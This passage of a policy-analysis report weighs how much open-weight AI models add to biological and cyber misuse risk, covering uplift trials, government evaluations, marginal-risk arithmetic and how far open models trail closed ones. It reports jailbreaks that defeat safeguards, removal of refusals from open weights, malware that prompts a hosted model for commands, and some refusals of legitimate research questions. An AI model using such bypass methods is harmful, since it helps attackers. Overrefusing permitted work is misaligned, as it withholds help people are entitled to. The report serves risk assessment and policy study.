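The participants may not have got the most out of the models. Two in five never uploaded a picture to a model, although the work included judging cells by eye. But participants who used the models more were not clearly better at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind may not have helped.

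The trial could understate what a determined person could do with AI today. The models it tested are more than a year old, and newer systems can use specialised biological software. A malicious person might also work for longer than the trial's eight weeks. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk.

However, the trial made parts of the project much easier than they would be in real life. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and they simplified some tasks, particularly the DNA assembly. Succeeding at separate tasks did not show that participants could set up a laboratory and carry out a whole project. If getting materials or equipment is the main obstacle, even a large uplift on the laboratory tasks would add little.

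No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models or of experienced biologists appears to have come out since. Reflection AI compared Beam with Kimi K3 in a small trial with novices, but the trial covered only planning, so it provides little evidence about whether either model would help someone do the laboratory work.

### Larger gains at the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when people could do the whole task on a computer. The eight sets of tasks included questions about laboratory problems, interpreting research findings and designing DNA. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without language models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and programming experience, mostly did one long task each, either with models or without. Participants had up to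 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

After statistical adjustment, access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so

5% → 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053

17% → 0.17 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.205

The odds of a right answer rose about fourfold. The share of right answers rose less, about 3.4-fold, but that is still a large gain. The 95% interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, excludes 1, the value that would mean no effect.

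On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 5.1% without AI models and 27.7% with them, while experts without models scored 22.2%. Three other tests had expert baselines, and novices with models beat the experts on two of them. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison does not show that a novice with a model is generally as good as a virologist.

The novices with models often did worse than the models alone. In molecular biology, for example, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. Participants sometimes rejected correct advice, and they had no reliable way to tell which advice was correct. When novices with models said they were completely confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. A better interface or more trust in the model might therefore increase uplift without any improvement in the model.

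Models made no clear difference on one long virology design task. The researchers gave everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, which probably removed much of what a model could have added. An accidental omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models also weakened the comparison.

Nearly 90% of participants who had access to models gave no indication that safeguards had caused them difficulty. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use, but that conclusion is too strong. Many of the questions had ordinary scientific uses, and a well-designed safeguard would not necessarily have blocked them. Still, if people can already get this kind of help from a closed model, removing an open-weight model's refusals would give them little extra help with the same tasks.

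The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares these studies and suggests that uplift may be considerably greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. This is plausible, but the studies also had different participants, tasks and measures, so the physical setting may not explain the whole difference.

### The UK government's findings on laboratory support

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, gives a more worrying account. It covers two years of tests on more than 30 advanced systems. In one study, people without scientific expertise wrote instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI models as for those who used the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

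Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports this odds ratio of 4.7 as success being almost five times more likely with AI, but the same odds ratio can mean very different increases in the number of people who succeed. If 2% of the internet group had succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean about 9% succeeded with AI, more than four times as many. If 40% had succeeded, it would mean about 76% did with AI, fewer than twice as many.

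The study also tested only the writing of instructions, not whether anyone could carry them out. AISI scores instructions of this kind for feasibility on a ten-point scale and has tried some of them in a laboratory to check the scores. These trials show that a model's plan can work when competent people follow it, but a novice might still fail.

AISI also found that the best systems were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot experiments. This could matter because the need to diagnose failed experiments is a large part of why laboratory work is hard to learn from a book. But the figure measures the quality of the advice, and participants in Hong and colleagues' trial often couldn't turn a model's advice into results.

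According to Transformer, AISI's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with access to AI. The UK government also said models were helping non-experts succeed at work that would previously have been beyond them. These statements appear to conflict with the Active Site trial. The statements and the trial's results might both be right if AISI used easier tasks, better models or more training than the trial did, or if it counted partial success.

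AISI said in the report that it hoped to release more of its research on how people perform in the laboratory. Without the number of people in each group and how many succeeded, outsiders can't work out how much of the success came from AI. A novice's success with a model is evidence of uplift only if similar novices usually fail without one. In Active Site's trial, more than half of the internet group grew cells without AI, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult.

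### People who already have the skills

Experts need less help than novices, but they may make better use of it. A trained biologist can recognise a bad answer and already has the manual skills that the trial's participants lacked. If the remaining obstacle is a difficult design problem or a lack of knowledge from a neighbouring field, a model might remove it. An expert may therefore gain little on easy tasks, where they would probably succeed anyway, but a great deal on tasks at the edge of their ability.

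Anthropic's June 2026 system card for its closed model Mythos 5 describes the model's tests and risks. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, its capability level for producing known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, the level for new ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors.

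This conclusion matters for open release because, if a developer published the weights of an equally capable model and its refusals proved easy to remove, people could have roughly the equivalent of a version without safeguards. The conclusion also concerns the people best able to run a very large model and fine-tune it further. Anthropic's judgement doesn't automatically apply to weaker models. The company considered the uplift from its less capable Sonnet 5 to be limited for people who otherwise could not develop such weapons.

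The judgement about Mythos 5 is an informed opinion, not a measured difference between groups of experts. Anthropic knows the model better than outsiders do and has a commercial reason not to exaggerate its danger. But Anthropic also competes with companies that publish their models' weights, and a warning about models without safeguards supports its case for keeping models closed. Independent trials with trained scientists would be more convincing than either argument about Anthropic's motives.

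Such trials would be hard to run. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies of uplift often had only eight to ten participants. Experts also differ greatly in skill, so in a small trial the results of one unusually good biologist could look like an effect of AI. The actors Anthropic's judgement is about also have money, equipment and colleagues, which a trial of individuals working alone would not reproduce.

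There are also far fewer well-resourced groups than novices. If a model helps only these groups, the number of people who could misuse it stays small, although each may be much more likely to succeed. Many governments that could make biological weapons have decided not to, for reasons largely unrelated to technical difficulty. Expert uplift therefore supports the fourth premise only for groups that also want to cause harm and lacked something the model provides.

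### Simulated attacks and human attackers

In computer security, a model can search code for flaws, run programs and respond to the results, as well as give advice. A novice who hands the whole task to the model doesn't need the kind of manual skills that held people back in the laboratory, so the model's own score better reflects what a person could do with it.

AISI grades cyber tasks by how much experience a human would need to complete them. By late 2025, models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 AISI tested the first model to complete an expert-level task, which would typically require more than ten years' experience. The length of tasks that models could finish unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. Mythos 5 is stronger still, and Anthropic reports that it scored far higher than the company's earlier Opus 4.8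 on skills such as turning a flaw into a working attack.

None of these tests includes a human attacker, so they don't measure uplift directly. A model that completes expert-level tasks could let a beginner succeed where they would otherwise fail. It may save time for a professional who could have done the work anyway, without making success on a given target much more likely. AISI's figures are consistent with large uplift for unskilled people, but Zhang and colleagues found that novices often did worse than the model alone, which is a reason not to assume that novices using a model would match its scores.

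A simulated attack also covers only part of a crime. Testers choose the target and usually know there is a way in. A criminal has to find a worthwhile victim, avoid defenders who may respond, and turn the access into money without getting caught. The UK government says AISI's results come from controlled tests and are not an assessment of real-world risk.

Low success rates are less reassuring in cybercrime than in a laboratory, because software can repeat an attempt cheaply:

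expected successful attacks = number of attempts × chance of success per attempt

Suppose a criminal can attack 20 organisations a month by hand, with a 5% chance of success against each. On average, one attack succeeds. If a model attacks 1,000 organisations a month for the criminal, with only a 1% chance of success against each, ten attacks succeed on average. The criminal's chance of at least one success rises from about 64% to almost 100%, which understates the tenfold increase in expected victims.

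A useful trial in computer security would record how much time and money attackers spend, as well as whether they succeed. It would also need defenders who behave as they would in a real organisation. In the work on Firefox flaws with the open-weight GLM 5.3, each attack cost roughly $1,000, but that covers only one technical step in a successful crime.

### Documented misuse of open-weight models

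Altered open-weight image models are already a common source of abuse material. There are fewer well-documented cases of hackers using open-weight language models, and in the known cases it is clearer that hackers used the models than that the models made them more capable.

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that an attack on Ukrainian officials had used malware called LameHug. It linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. LameHug sent prompts to an open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face's hosting service and ran the commands the model returned, which collected information about the infected computer and copied documents.

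This was state-linked espionage against real targets, so it is stronger evidence of misuse than any laboratory demonstration. But experienced hackers could easily have written such commands themselves. The model may have made the malware more flexible or harder to recognise without enabling an attack that would otherwise have failed. The hackers also used a hosted copy of the model, so the company hosting it could in principle have seen the requests and stopped them.

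In June 2025, the security company Cato Networks reported a more ordinary criminal use, after examining two chatbots sold under the name WormGPT that would write fraudulent emails and programs for stealing passwords. One appeared to run on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The other served much the same purpose but appeared to run on Grok, a closed model, through xAI's own service. The sellers had apparently just instructed existing models to ignore their safeguards.

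In another case, the security company ESET announced in August 2025 that it had found ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write its attack programs. Researchers at New York University then identified it as their own research prototype, and it had no known victims. The prototype showed that a small open-weight model running on a local machine could do part of the work of a ransomware attack.

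The small number of known cases is weak evidence that such misuse is rare, because investigators usually learn that someone ran a downloaded model only if the malware contains traces of the model or somebody sells access to it. A person who uses the model to write an ordinary program and then deletes the conversation may leave no sign that AI was involved.

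## How much risk an open release adds to what already exists

The fifth premise of the case for restriction is that a model gives people more help than they could get without it. Misuse of an open-weight model does not establish this. For example, one WormGPT chatbot apparently ran on Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral, and another apparently ran on a closed model. If Mistral had never published Mixtral, a buyer of the first could have used the second. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) called marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, the critical question about open models and judged the evidence on it quite limited.

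### Marginal risk as a sum

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, measure the marginal risk of deliberate misuse against closed models or older technology. Written out, it is a sum over everyone who might misuse the model and every harm they might cause:

marginal risk = Σₐ Σₕ [P(a causes h if the developer publishes) − P(a causes h if not)] × severity(h)

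Here a is an actor and h is a harm of a particular kind and size. Both probabilities have to cover the same period, which has to be long because the released files stay in circulation.

Suppose that a release raises the chance of a successful fraud by one percentage point for each of 10,000 petty criminals, and that each fraud costs the victim $5,000. The expected added harm is 10,000 × 0.01 × $5,000, or $500,000. Suppose the release also raises the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in 100,000 for each of ten well-resourced groups. That adds 10 × 0.00001 × $10 billion, or $1 million, which is twice the expected harm from fraud. Police might notice a hundred extra frauds, but no experiment could detect a change of one in 100,000, so people who agree about everything measurable can still disagree about marginal risk.

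If someone would have done the same harm with another tool, their use of the released model adds no risk, however much they use it. A release can also reduce risk by helping somebody prevent a harm.

### Six steps for assessing added risk

Nobody can fill in every term, so Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing one kind of misuse at a time, based on how computer-security specialists analyse threats. Applied to spear phishing, which is fraud by emails tailored to one recipient, the steps are:

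1. Identify the threat, including who would send the emails, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this fraud already happens without open models. Criminals have long written such emails by hand.
3. Describe the existing defences. Filters in email programs and operating systems can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them.
4. Give evidence of what open models add, in light of the existing fraud and the existing filters.
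5. Estimate how easily defenders could respond to the addition, perhaps by using the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to check seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, from disinformation to voice-cloning scams. They judged the analysis incomplete in six. None of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues did not conclude that the studies were wrong. They also think these gaps explain why the debate had been so heated, since researchers who seemed to disagree were covering different steps under different assumptions.

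One study found that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet. In a summary, Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, calls a study from MIT a cautionary tale because its researchers did not compare open models with closed models or web search.

The authors then made two preliminary assessments of their own. They judged that open models add little marginal risk in the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had fuzzing programs, which feed software unusual input until something breaks, and free kits for testing whether a system can be broken into. Defenders could use language models to find the same flaws and repair them. A closed model's developer could monitor its users but would struggle to tell attackers from programmers, who often look for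 flaws for legitimate reasons.

That judgement dates from February 2024, when the authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated this work with open models. It also rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The working Firefox attacks that the open-weight GLM 5.3 produced in October 2026 are a good reason to repeat the assessment, though they don't prove that the marginal risk is now high.

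### Abuse made with open image models

By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues judge the marginal risk considerable in their other assessment, which covers sexual images made by altering pictures of people without their consent, and they cite several real incidents. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and later with face-swapping software. One Telegram bot built on these older techniques produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models added the ability to fine-tune a model on a specific person, and once somebody shares the tuned model, others can use it with little skill. A company running a closed image service can enforce limits on such requests, but users of an open model can easily get round them. Many open image models also run on a phone or laptop, so hardware is not the barrier it is with the largest language models.

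The gravest harm of this kind is synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues find that modified open-weight image models are now the most common tools for making it, based partly on work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the amount of it may overwhelm law enforcement.

Some offenders would have used another tool if this one had not existed, so a tool's popularity does not show how much material it added. But older tools took more skill and closed services can block such requests, so these offenders probably would not all have succeeded. The evidence of added harm is also stronger here than for weapons, because one person can do everything on one computer and making the images is already a serious harm. Investigators can examine the images and the models used to make them,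 whereas researchers who study biological weapons have to estimate the chance of something that has not happened.

Even here, the marginal risk of the next release could be small. Kapoor and colleagues note that people will go on misusing the image models already published, whatever safeguards later ones have. A new model that was no better for this purpose would add little harm, although the total would remain severe. For non-consensual images in general, they think it is no longer feasible to stop the underlying models from spreading, but that it is feasible and warranted to act against copies tailored for abuse and against the distribution of the images.

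### GLM-5.2 compared with search engines and earlier open models

How much a model adds depends on what one compares it with. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, is a good example because several outside groups tested it. Stronger open-weight models have come out since. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares it with one other open-weight model and three closed ones:

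| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Opus 4.8 (closed) | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Mythos Preview (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | no result | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3% | about 32% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| FrontierScience | 74.5% | 73.5% | 79.5% | 79.0% | 83.0% |

On ExploitBench, a model is given a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 signs of success that the model achieves, from crashing the program to taking control of it, averaged over 41 flaws. CTF-Archive consists of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, and FrontierScience consists of science olympiad problems. CAISI switched off the filters around the closed models for these tests, so the scores are closer to what those models can do than to what an ordinary customer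 would get.

Compared with a search engine, GLM-5.2 adds a lot of risk in computer security. A search engine can find an explanation of a flaw or a ready-made attack tool, but it can't write a new program, run it and correct the mistakes. The added risk in biology is less clear. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet alone. Those studies used much older models, and later trials of how much models help people have found different results for laboratory work than for computer work.

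A search engine alone is no longer a realistic baseline, though, because anyone who has one can also use many language models. GLM-5.2 looks much less significant when compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an earlier open-weight model. It leads by one point on the science problems, which is well within the margin of error, and by about seven points in hacking, where CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from only some of the challenges. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports a clearer difference on an index of economically useful tasks, 51 against 44, but few of those tasks have much to do with causing harm. By this baseline, releasing GLM-5.2 added some risk of cyberattacks and probably very little risk of misuse in science.

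### Closed models whose safeguards hold, and ones whose safeguards fail

On capability alone, GLM-5.2 added nothing to what closed models could already do. CAISI and AISI both found its hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* put it in the same range but found it less reliable. The model made some progress on open-ended research tasks involving real software but completed none of them.

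The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology capability. GLM-5.2 refused none of the test tasks, which covered offensive hacking and biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2 could therefore easily be more useful to an attacker than Opus 4.7, despite being less capable.

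A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let q be the chance that an attacker gets past a closed model's safeguards. An attacker who gets past those of GPT-5.5 has a model that scores 40.7% on ExploitBench and doesn't need GLM-5.2. One who fails gets no help from GPT-5.5, but can fall back on GLM-5.2 and its 21.4%. On average, then,

score added by GLM-5.2 = (1 − q) × 21.4 percentage points

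GLM-5.2 adds the full 21.4 points if the closed model's safeguards always hold, 10.7 if they fail half the time, and 2.1 if they fail nine times in ten. The estimated effect of the same release can therefore vary tenfold depending on how reliable closed models' safeguards are assumed to be. These figures are benchmark points, which don't measure the amount of harm, and they don't account for the risk that an attacker who keeps probing a closed service will be banned.

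The value of q varies between companies. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that work for many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For anyone who knows one of these prompts, q is close to 1 until the company fixes the problem. Attackers can also choose among closed models, so the relevant q is that of the least protected model good enough for the job. Opus 4.7's firm refusals do little to raise the marginal risk of GLM-5.2 if another closed model will do the same work for anyone with the right prompt. Kapoor and colleagues similarly warn against assuming that closed release is inherently safer.

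SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused nothing also depends on what the testers asked. The model refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. It never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building an attack but state no malicious purpose, and a sensible attacker wouldn't state one either. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested but much more often than the American ones.

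Even a perfect refusal score would have barely lowered the marginal risk of GLM-5.2, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals or download a copy with them already removed. Tse and colleagues conclude that the same capability is more likely to lead to unchecked misuse in an open-weight model than in a closed one, and that developers should therefore set lower thresholds for concern before an open release. Their argument is more persuasive because Z.AI, which developed GLM-5.2 and has a commercial interest in open weights, helped write the paper.

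Closed models can also be more dangerous than open ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a joint test of Kimi K3 by the US and UK institutes, also on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe outcome, running any code it chose on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. With their safeguards off, the most capable closed models did so about 20 times on average. Judging by this test, an attacker would gain far more from jailbreaking one of those models than from having Kimi K3's weights, although further training might improve Kimi K3. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which sells closed models, warned in August 2026 that open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The Kimi K3 result suggests that open-weight models had not reached that level a month earlier.

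### Small additions that accumulate

Developers who compare each new model with the latest open-weight ones may approve a long series of releases that together add a great deal of risk. Suppose that the rule is to allow any release that adds no more than 10% to the risk left by the one before. After n releases that each add the full 10%,

total risk = starting risk × 1.1ⁿ

If a rule allows each release to add 10% to the existing risk, ten releases can multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Nobody would have decided to accept that total increase of about 160%, even though each decision followed the rule. The 10% is only an illustration. Wallace and colleagues raised the same concern about accumulating risk in relation to their own comparison of gpt-oss with other open models. Kapoor and colleagues list three limits of their framework, including that it gives no way to weigh the benefits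 of a release and cannot cover unforeseen risks, but they do not list accumulation.

The problem is worse because small increases are hard to detect. A trial the size of Active Site's could easily miss a 10% increase, and might not detect even the combined effect of all ten increases. If "no significant increase" counts as no increase, the rule might never block a release.

Risk need not keep growing by 10% with each release. Two models with the same abilities help the same people with the same tasks, so the second may add almost nothing. Defences also improve between releases, as companies repair flaws and learn to recognise new kinds of attack. If these improvements remove 5% of the risk each time, every release multiplies the risk by 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045, and ten releases multiply it by about 1.55. If they remove 10% each time, the total slowly falls. The objection that small increases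 accumulate is therefore strongest when models improve faster than defences, and for harms where defenders have little they can improve.

One remedy is to compare every release with the models available on a fixed date, which would make the total increase over ten releases obvious. But it would also make the tenth developer look responsible for the whole increase, when withholding the tenth model would have prevented only the last step, from about 2.36 to 2.59 times the starting risk. A recent baseline is right for judging what one release changes, but a government also needs a fixed baseline to judge whether its general policy on releases is working.

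### Whether others will publish anyway

Another argument for release is that withholding a model changes little if a rival is about to publish one just as capable. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It reported in August that Chinese developers were going ahead with open-weight models trained for computer security, while some American companies were slowing their releases because of security risks.

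The argument is really about time. If a rival publishes an equal model three months later, withholding avoids three months of added risk. If nobody does, it avoids the risk for as long as the developer holds out. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a rival will publish in three months and a 20% chance that no one will within a year. Over that year, withholding the model prevents an average of

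0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.8 months

of added risk. Half of this comes from the unlikely case in which no rival publishes. A developer who is fairly confident that others will publish can therefore still have a good reason to wait, if the harm is serious enough.

The rival's model also has to match the withheld one in the dangerous ability, and similar scores on general tests don't guarantee that. Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill, while Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 by having it practise finding software flaws in controlled environments. A company with a model unusually good at virology could not justify publishing it by pointing to a rival's model that matches it at programming.

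The argument that an open release adds little risk is weakest for the developer in the lead. When GLM-5.2 came out, it was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world, so Z.ai could not argue that an equally capable one was already available, only that one would follow. Publishing the weights may also help competitors catch up sooner, because they can build on the model. Tse and colleagues count this ability to build on existing systems as a benefit of open weights for less well-funded researchers.

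The argument that other companies would publish a similar model anyway can become circular. If three companies each publish because they expect the other two to, each prediction is correct, but all three might have waited if they had expected the others to wait. The argument is a reasonable objection to asking one company to hold back alone. It is much weaker against a rule that binds all the companies able to publish such a model, because the rule would change what the others do. If the rule binds only the companies in one country, the objection still applies to whatever developers elsewhere would publish.

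Developers who usually publish their weights sometimes delay doing so. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios, and delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. The model launched in mid-August and was in use as an open-weight model in October, so the delay lasted at most about two and a half months. During that time, other developers could not cite GLM-5.3 as a model that anyone could already download.

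## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The fifth premise also depends on time. A person who can't get past a closed model's safeguards has to wait until someone releases an open-weight model of the same ability. Lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Recent estimates range from about two months to more than seven. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers test and when they start counting.

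### Months behind and points behind

For a level of capability c,

lag(c) = date an open-weight model first reaches c − date a closed model first reaches c

A gap in score instead compares the best models of the two kinds on a single day. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of February 2025, scores 142.0, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released fourteen months later, scores 159.4. That is a rise of about 15 points a year, so a lag of four months should correspond to

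15 × 4 ÷ 12 = 5 points

For individual models, a gap in score doesn't convert neatly into a lag in time. Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, with a score of 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had already passed that level on 18 November 2025, with 153.5, so the lag was at least five months. OpenAI's best model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 6.1 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which was 7.8 points ahead, so the gap in score grew by more than a quarter while the lag grew by only three days.

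Closed scores rise in jumps, so the first closed model to reach an open model's score usually overshoots it, as Gemini 3 Pro did here by almost two points. Counting from that model's release gives a shorter lag than the gap in score suggests. This may partly explain why Epoch AI's own averages, a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, don't fit the rule of 15 points a year.

A small error in a model's score can also cause a large error in its estimated lag. Epoch AI gives a range of 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6. If its true score were 150.0, GPT-5 had already matched it by 7 August 2025, and the lag would be more than eight months. The average lag over several models is therefore more reliable than the lag for any one model.

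### General capability

Epoch AI's four-month average, published in May 2026, covers the most capable open-weight models since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and about 7 points. The points in the two estimates are not comparable, because Epoch AI likened the earlier 7 points to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which are less than 3 points apart in the May 2026 table. The months are easier to compare, and the change from three to four is small given how uncertain the scores are.

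Mozilla's estimate of September 2026 uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla put the lag at 4.4 months and calculated that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models could therefore handle tasks about

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as open ones could. Mozilla also calculated that open models' horizon doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but trends fitted this roughly are a poor basis for such a forecast. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*.

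In the most recent measurement, dated 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*) used an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. For each major open-weight model, he counted back from the day its weights became public to the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag on that day |
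|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

These figures show no steady trend. They also measure each model's lag on its release day, when it is shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. If the next leading open-weight model came out four months after Kimi K3.1 Pro and was also 64 days behind, the lag would climb to about 184 days just before that release and average about 124 days over the four months. The average lag over a whole period can therefore be about twice the lag on release days,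 even when both are calculated from the same model scores.

### Computer security

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AISI in July 2026, gives the most careful public estimate of the gap in a dangerous ability. It reports results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as cryptography or taking a program apart to see how it works. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

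The other test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

AISI summarised these results as a lag of four to seven months. That range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability, so DeepSeek's lag on this test must have been longer than seven months.

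In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months. The lag in hacking therefore seems to have shortened, although outsiders can't check the older tests. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track during a long task. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leans towards a general weakness. In *Import AI 465*, he takes the results to mean that open models look strong on narrow tasks but generalise less well (Clark, 2026). His company sells closed models, but the difference between the two kinds of test is some evidence for his view.

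Kimi K3 was released in the same month. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with GLM-5.2 and with the most capable American models, whose filters the testers had switched off. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%.

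The institutes did not convert these results into months, which would be hard to do. Late steps in an attack may be much harder than early ones, so a difference of eleven steps does not correspond to a fixed amount of time. The lag may be short if the only measure is whether a model has ever finished such an attack. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 twelve weeks before Kimi K3 came out. Kimi K3 was clearly further behind on reliability. The institutes call the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone.

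Moonshot's next model may have narrowed the lag. The published Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the tasks on the company's own unverified hacking test, up from 33.3% for Kimi K3, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. AISI had not published a newer estimate of the lag by late November.

### Running costs

An open-weight model that trails by five months may still appeal to an attacker if it is much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI found that a full run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

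The price of one Opus run would therefore buy about 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.99⁷¹ ≈ 51%

Low prices make up for unreliability because they allow repeated attempts, but if the model lacked a necessary skill and always got stuck at the same step, 71 runs would achieve no more than one.

Open-weight models are cheap partly because any cloud company can sell access to them. In July 2026, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest other provider charged $0.18, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. The largest open-weight models have a smaller price advantage. In Artificial Analysis tests cited in the same article, the average cost per task was $0.04 for DeepSeek's best model, $0.95 for Kimi K3 and $2.75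 for Anthropic's Fable.

### Why the estimates differ

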